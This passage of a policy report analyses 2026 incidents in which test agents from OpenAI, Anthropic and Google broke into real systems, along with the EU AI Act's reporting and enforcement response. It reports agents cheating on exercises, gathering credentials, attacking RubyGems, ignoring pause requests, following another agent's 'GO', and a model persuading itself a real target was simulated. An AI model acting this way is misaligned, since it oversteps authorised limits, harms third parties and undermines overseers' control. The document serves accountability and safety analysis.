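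The evidence of autonomy and planning is strong. Without anyone directing them, the agents worked for days, divided up tasks and built on one another's discoveries. OpenAI unknowingly wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt a damaged internal service, and the agents created another. But their coordination was far from perfect, and some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

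The agents were mostly pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, which was a correct answer. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but carried on because they thought the marking also checked their method. The marking did not check it, so the later attacks could not have improved their scores.

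Some agents drifted further from their instructions and stopped working on their own exercises to collect access and credentials for the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, because access helps with almost any task. But these agents were trying to pass tests, so their behaviour is weak evidence that any of them had a lasting goal of its own. One agent paused because it judged a step unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others read the board and refused to join in. As in Vaid's experiments on cheating, an agent's conduct depended partly on what other agents were doing.

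The test boundary was clear enough that some agents recognised they were crossing it, but OpenAI had not protected it well, leaving out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test, the normal ChatGPT set-up cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring result may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

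An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. Under the Code, this looks like a near miss that should have prompted a reassessment. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

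METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The analysis therefore offers little independent confirmation of OpenAI's account of May and June, when the behaviour developed.

### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that RubyGems suspended new registrations in May during a flood of about 2,000 malicious packages. In September, outside researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents.

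*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) reviews the evidence that the attack came from OpenAI's agents. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name or author details, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The agents also sought the same sort of files as agents that had taken over some disused wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison finds this last point the most convincing.

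Many of the packages collected public documents from UK government websites, but the agents also tried to steal access keys. It is not clear whether they succeeded. OpenAI said the tasks were benign, and *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that the company was investigating.

An agent can use a harmful method to carry out a harmless task. An agent told to gather documents may treat a public library as a convenient tool, just as the agent in the earlier flight example might open a credit card to get a discount. An assessor would need to see the agents' instructions and permissions to tell whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never had one.

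### Anthropic's and Google's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which a model got into real organisations' systems. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

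Six runs are about one in 23,500. This figure says little about the models' propensities, because it depends on how often a run happened to offer a real target. The models' written reasoning says more, and it differed between the three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and did not stop in any of them for that reason. It obtained several hundred rows of a company's data.
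- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. The harmful code it released ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model well but Mythos 5 less well, because Mythos 5 worked through a long series of obstacles that should have made it doubt its conclusion. Its behaviour shows persistent planning as well as a false belief, and Anthropic accepts that the behaviour fell short.

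Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system carried on because they assumed it was part of the challenge. This explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model apparently carried on with an assigned task after it had good reason to stop. That is a dangerous form of goal pursuit even if the model has no goal of its own.

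Google confirmed its case on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular had tested Gemini against a fictional company whose name overlapped with a real internet domain, and that internet access was open by mistake. Google said that Gemini stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that the incident was not misalignment. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) also attributes the breaches to human error.

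The public evidence supports that view, although Gemini stopped only after gaining access. Anthropic describes a similar mix-up over names in one of its incidents. When several developers use the same outside tester, one incorrectly set boundary can affect all of them, so each provider should do its own check of an environment before putting a model in it.

### Which incidents OpenAI and Anthropic reported

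OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and published its account on 30 July. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, Anthropic had until 29 July to report. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before going public. That is consistent with OpenAI meeting the deadline, but Anthropic could have informed them before publishing and still missed it.

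In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a disused wiki as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. Hennis doubts that the event met the Act's definition, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. Under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for companies to report events that may not qualify. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks.

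A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems by 18 September. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required one. Euractiv is more careful and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. The spokesperson's confirmation therefore does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

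Even so, it is odd that OpenAI reported the occupation of a disused wiki but not an attack that forced a widely used service to suspend registrations. If the RubyGems attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI suspected its agents from 11 September, when the researchers published, the Code's reporting deadline expired on 16 September. A provider that is unsure how serious an incident is can send a short first report and correct it later.

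### The Commission's response since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and first used them later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first requests for information on 26 August, in the week they went out, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, the date of the Commission's public statement. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Some concerned security and others copyright or transparency.

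Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 30. In August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said the Commission had not sent the security requests to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. In an October interview, she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The interview was public by 9 October, the date of dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

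*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its requests after judging these insufficient. Most likely, therefore, the AI Office sent a general round of requests in late August that left out both companies, then sent them separate requests about the incidents by early October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) traces the disclosure to Virkkunen's speech in Dublin on 14 October, but that speech named neither company.

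According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are sensible because a company could fix the fault behind one incident and still be unable to detect the next.

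The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Almost three months later, it had done none of these. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

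### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If so, those duties covered every model in these incidents that met the conditions for systemic risk, whether or not it was on sale.

Some lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act before a model reaches the market.

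That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape from a closed test does not fit that definition well, even though the models attacked real systems.

The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 would make little sense if its duties began only at release. The article requires providers to evaluate their models and assess the risks, and under Recital 114 they should evaluate them particularly before a model first goes on the market. But these checks could be conditions for selling a model rather than rules for every experiment. A company that tests a model and never sells it would have no duties for that model. OpenAI's internal research model is the clearest example.

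The Commission may be able to act without winning this argument. If a provider already sells a model in the EU, it must keep assessing that model's risks, and an incident with a similar internal model is relevant evidence. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol agents took part in the attack. The Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for Sol adequately considered such behaviour. This would require Sol to be available in the EU, and the Commission has declined to say which versions are.

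Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether companies have kept their commitments under the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and its rules cover internal use. The Code has limited legal effect, so a broken commitment would support a case under Article 55 but would not be enough on its own.

The remedies also fit released models better than unreleased ones. OpenAI had already quarantined its research model's weights, so an order to withdraw the model from the market would have achieved nothing. Pandit points out that a provider can always say it has shut down one model and moved to another. An order requiring better isolation for all tests of a certain kind would do more to prevent the next incident, but it would depend most heavily on the Commission's broad reading of the Act.

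Gori draws a comparison with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Regulators could accept that argument alone from an AI provider, or they could examine what the provider did to prevent the loss of control. The second approach seems better suited to these cases, because all three companies could say they never meant their models to attack anyone, but their precautions differed.

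The Commission's case is strong for models on sale in the EU and weaker for models that are never released. Until a court decides, a provider that intends to sell a model in the EU has good reason to treat its duties as starting with training, and it will need most of the same records for release anyway.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff count different groups. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit responsible for evaluations. Fortune reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. If all of them worked on safety, the office would have about 78 safety staff.

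That is probably enough people to send requests to 30 companies and read the replies, but too few to check every claim independently. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in its review of just one kind of test. If each run took ten minutes to read, 40 people would need almost 15 weeks of full-time work to read them all. The AI Office will have to rely on automated searches, random samples and outside experts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already helps and was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

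Random samples would be of limited use for incidents this rare. Only six of the 141,006 runs were relevant, so an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have about a 4% chance of finding one or more. The AI Office could learn more by planting a few known examples in a provider's logs, with the provider's agreement, and checking whether the provider's search finds them. This would require far fewer staff and would show whether a report of "no further incidents" deserves much confidence.

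Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, technical expertise and political backing. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their computing use and test results. Extra staff would help with both but could not resolve the dispute over unreleased models, which affects how much the AI Office can demand to see.
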